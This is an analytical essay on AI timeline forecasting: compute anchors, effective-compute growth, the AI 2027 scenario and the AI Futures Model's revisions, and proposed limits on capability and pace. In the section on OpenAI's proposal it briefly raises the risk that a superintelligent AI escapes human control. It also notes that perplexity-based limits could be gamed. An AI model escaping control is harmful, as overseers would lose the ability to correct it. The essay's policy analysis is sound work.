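A timeline model calculates a date for an AI milestone from three numbers: how much of a resource the milestone requires (R), how much AI has now (C), and the factor by which the supply grows each year (g). This makes the reasoning behind the date explicit, whereas a survey respondent can name a date without explaining it.

wait in years = log(R/C) / log g

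If AI needs 10³⁰ calculations, developers can afford 10²⁶ today, and that amount grows tenfold each year, they will be able to afford enough in four years. The number of calculations needed is the hardest of these figures to choose, because nobody has built such a system.

### Biological anchors

Early forecasters estimated R from the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

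In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system.

The lowest anchor was the computation in one human upbringing. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to mature, the total is 10²⁴. The highest was the computation in all of evolution. Cotra estimated that the animals alive at a typical moment together perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, and nervous systems have existed for more than 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is around 10⁴¹. For the other four anchors, which lay in between, Cotra used the size of the brain or the genome to guess how large a network engineers would have to train.

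The evolution anchor is a deliberately cautious figure. Natural selection is a wasteful search, so engineers with as much computation as evolution used would presumably find something that works. The anchor isn't a strict upper bound, because evolution may have been lucky and because the anchor includes only the computation in nervous systems, not the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Cotra gave it a weight of 10%.

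The highest and lowest anchors differ by 17 powers of ten. Covering that range would take 17 years if the supply of computation grew tenfold a year, but 56 if it only doubled. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms, and got a median of 2050. Two years later, she moved her own median to about 2040.

Taken literally, the lowest anchor was too low, because GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computation and did not cause an industrial revolution. The highest now looks far too high. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The evolution anchor is a quadrillion times that number.

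The middle anchors are harder to judge because Cotra measured R in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since then, 10²⁶ operations today are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020 terms. If they have become six times as efficient every year, the figure is 5 × 10³⁰, which is within the range of the middle anchors. Both rates are much faster than Cotra had expected.

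Later models kept this approach but added the effect of AI on AI research. Davidson's version originally gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson assumed.

### Growth of effective compute

The supply side of these models is effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same result.

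1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. After ten years at that rate, for every AI that can run today, the world could in principle run more copies than there are people.

None of the three numbers is certain. If spending grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the product would be about 6. One study that Genewein and colleagues cite found that algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the product to more than 20.

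| Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 60 million | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 10 billion | 3 years |
| 20 times | 10 trillion | 2.3 years |

If effective compute grows 20-fold a year rather than 6-fold, it will be about three times as large after one year and about 170,000 times as large after a decade.

Errors compound this badly only when they persist from year to year. Suppose each of the three factors could be off by 30%, independently of the others. Their product could then typically be off by a factor of 1.6. If it were off by that much in the same direction every year, the ten-year forecast would be off by a factor of 94. If the errors were unrelated from year to year, they would partly cancel, and the forecast would typically be off by a factor of only about 4. Misjudging a long-run trend therefore distorts the forecast much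 more than failing to predict a few unusual years.

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not be enough to forecast ability, because it is unclear how ability grows with compute. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They think the actual relationship could be anywhere in between, and feedback from AI research could make growth faster still.

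### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a month-by-month story of how a fictional company might automate its own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027.

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely year, but many people took it to be the team's median. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

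The scenario made enough specific predictions to be checked. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes most of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

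Some of the story's details were less accurate. The fictional company's first major model took 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, at least 40 times as many as most of the Claude models of 2026. The story also overestimated how well AI would handle ordinary work. Naam calculates that the story's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have measured inside their companies.

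### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also builds a mathematical model. The December 2025 version replaces the biological anchors with METR's time horizon. Its inputs include computing power, the number of human researchers, the current time horizon and how fast that horizon is growing. Its main output is how much AI speeds up AI research over time, which gives dates for a series of milestones.

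An automated coder is an AI that can do all of a company's programming. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need by extending METR's trend to a time horizon that the forecaster considers long enough. A superhuman AI researcher can also match the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. At that point AI can do all the research on its own.

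The model then simulates how fast such a system improves itself. It defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

With Lifland's median settings, the simulated loop does not sustain itself through research taste alone, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The forecasters assume that any plateau is far above human level, so the model's upper limit on intelligence usually has little effect before AI reaches superintelligence. They may have good reasons for that assumption, but because it is built into the model, the model's dates are not additional evidence against the convergence claim.

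The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings come from data and the rest are guesses. To show the effect of this uncertainty, it runs the model many times with different settings drawn from plausible ranges. Lifland set his overall forecast about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. His 80% range for an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

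The assumed growth of time horizons matters especially. Kokotajlo's version assumed that they would grow faster than exponentially. Changing only this assumption, to ordinary exponential growth, moved his date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Also using METR's faster recent trend gave a date of 2030.

### The criticism of the 2025 model

That assumption was also central to the main outside criticism of the earlier model behind *AI 2027*. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique arguing that the accelerating curve had little theoretical or empirical support and largely determined the model's result.

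In one version of the earlier model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take a total of

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whatever its starting length. Suppose AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours. It would reach that in 34 months starting from one hour, or 46 months starting from one second. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter adds only a year, so the date hardly depends on what AI can do now. With ordinary exponential growth, the same difference would add almost five years.

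Lifland accepted some of the corrections but defended the curve's general shape. The AI Futures Project still argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend upward, but the forecast depends on when the bend begins, which the argument doesn't establish.

### How the forecasts moved

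The project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later since April 2025. It has also changed its headline milestone several times, which can make comparisons misleading, so the table only compares forecasts for the same milestone. The first row's milestone, a superhuman coder, is a more demanding version of an automated coder. It matches a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, with 30 copies of each working 30 times as fast.

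| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (model with Lifland's median settings) | January 2027, made in April 2025 | December 2031, made in December 2025 | Corrections to the model |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Late 2029, made in December 2025 | Mid-2028, made in April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Automated coder (Lifland's median) | Early 2032, made in December 2025 | Mid-2030, made in April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons |
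| Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo, the most optimistic about speed), made in August 2026 | May to November 2027 (the whole team's medians), made in November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Little of the five-year delay in the first row came from new evidence. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model left out the increasing difficulty of improving software, and it contained a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Changes to other settings added the last year. The delay was only a little over three years when measured from the old model's slower, exponential version, which gave September 2028.

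By April 2026, progress in programming had been faster than the team expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple calculation shows the effect of these two changes. Suppose the horizon is one hour and grows exponentially. At 5.5 months per doubling, it would reach three working years (6,000 hours) in 69 months. At 4 months per doubling, it would reach one working year in 44 months. The date moves two years earlier, and about a quarter of that shift comes from lowering the target from three working years to one, which reflects an opinion about what programming requires.

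The team disliked depending on that opinion. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. Their forecasts became slightly earlier.

### The November 2026 forecast

The team then changed its view within three months because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In the August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

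The team kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the date later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

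The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on recent data from one company. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates are too early.

A surprising measurement can also be wrong. Suppose a large speed-up really had only a 4% chance of happening, and METR was certain to detect one if it happened but had a 10% chance of reporting one if it didn't. The chance that the speed-up was real would then be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 29%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong. I think that is mostly right, given how uncertain the model's settings were and that Anthropic's own staff reported large gains, but they are now forecasting with a model that has just failed a test.

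In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli objects to a different step. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, not what happens afterwards. An AI that had mastered AI research might still need data from medicine, law or business to match the best people in those fields, and that data could be slow to collect. METR's evidence therefore shouldn't change the mind of someone who already expected AI to hit a ceiling at that stage. This seems to me the strongest objection to the November forecast, though it does not affect the date for the superhuman AI researcher.

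Correcting a model's errors may also make its dates less accurate. The April 2025 model contained real errors, and correcting them moved the date for automated coding into the 2030s. But if the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is right, the original model's dates were closer than the corrected model's, because such a researcher could also do all the coding. The original model's errors may have happened to offset something it left out.

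### A limit that people choose

The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much. A timeline model can include such a slowdown only if someone guesses when it will happen and how strict it will be, because past growth in computing power doesn't show whether companies will agree to slow down.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason for limiting even an AI that shares our goals: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also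 be beyond our control."

A plateau of this kind would be close to what the convergence claim predicts, but it would happen because people had decided to keep AI at that level.

To enforce a limit, companies need to measure what they are limiting. Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the measure a week earlier. Perplexity is e^L, where L is a pretrained model's average loss on a test text, so it falls as prediction improves. By OpenAI's figures, it was 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 when the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Companies would agree not to go below a certain value until they could monitor and understand their models well enough to pass a stated milestone.

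A limit on computing power would be simpler, but it would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained five years from now with the same amount of computation as one trained today would have 243 times as much effective compute. Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining, whether they come from chips or ideas. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it much better than computing power, but isn't sure it is the right measure.

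### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and explaining why a limit based on them would not be enough. The most important problem is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures show almost the same loss, about 0.904, for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A limit on perplexity would treat these models as equal, although they differ mainly in reinforcement learning and score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

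Companies that reached the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. He also thinks the measure is easy to game. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so the results are not comparable, and a company could choose a test text that makes its models look weaker. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's two essays do not mention outside checks.

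Some evidence suggests that a limit on perplexity would make progress about half as fast. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning once it was the only way forward, and the limit would then slow them less.

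A single limit would also leave AI at very different levels in different fields, because no perplexity value corresponds to human level in all of them.

Cheaper computing would make any limit harder to maintain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. If training costs fell in a similar way, an agreement that needs to cover only a handful of companies today would eventually have to cover thousands of organisations.

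### A waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limiting how fast AI advances instead of how capable it becomes in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). Among other legal requirements, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A fixed wait slows fast progress proportionally more than slow progress. If each generation of models takes six months to build, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 40%. If AI researchers could build a generation in two weeks, the same wait would make the cycle more than six times as long. There could be at most about four to six generations a year. The feedback model in which software becomes infinitely good in a finite time would no longer apply, because infinitely many waits would take forever.

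The rule would still allow AI to improve without end, though. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a company could release a series of slightly stronger models without triggering the wait.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

AI forecasts can change what people do about AI. Fisher and Severini argue that if people believe AGI will transform society, they have a strong reason to build it before their rivals. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge similarly predicted in 1993 that people would do anything to be the first to create superintelligent machines. A forecast of early AGI could therefore attract the money and talent that make it come true.

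Publishing this forecast can also make it wrong. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly because they wanted companies to pause or slow down. If governments and companies take their advice, a superhuman AI researcher may not arrive in 2027, and critics may then call the forecast a failure.

Publishing a forecast of AGI can change the chance of AGI. Suppose the chance by a certain date is 80% if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 80% would then lower the chance to 40%, and only a forecast of about 53% would remain correct after publication. Forecasts might instead encourage racing. If the chance were 30% plus half the published figure, publishing 30% would raise it to 45%, and only a forecast of 60% would remain correct. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for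 AI, and some companies may take precautions while others race.

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by stating a condition, as Lifland and colleagues do. But if a slowdown happens, nobody can find out what would have happened without it. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. If a later chart shows slower progress at OpenAI that autumn, the pause would be one explanation, but a forecaster who didn't know about it might interpret the slowdown as a plateau.

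### Planning for several futures

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to spend less time debating exact probabilities and more time preparing for scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could prepare for early AGI in the same way.

The study recommends deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider. For example, anyone planning for a slow arrival would have to revise their assumptions if AI completed software projects of several weeks on its own or did more than half of AI research. METR already reports that AI can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, so the first event may be close, although real projects are messier than METR's tests.

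Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues propose continuing to invest in innovation whatever the timeline, adjusting help for workers as effects on jobs appear, and basing security measures on what AI can actually do. Fewer decisions would then depend on a forecast date.

They also want forecasts to compare policies. A 20% chance of AGI by 2030 does not help an official decide whether to require a waiting period. Knowing that the chance was 20% without the rule and 12% with it would be more useful. Such forecasts are harder to score, because the government will choose only one policy, so nobody will see the result of the other.

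Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some people at the leading companies expect, much of this preparation may come too late. They also mostly assume that investment and progress will continue. They mention that a technical plateau, a shortage of credit, new regulation or a public backlash could bring a long period of stagnation, but they do not develop that scenario. A government that wanted to prepare for the full range of futures would have to develop it itself.
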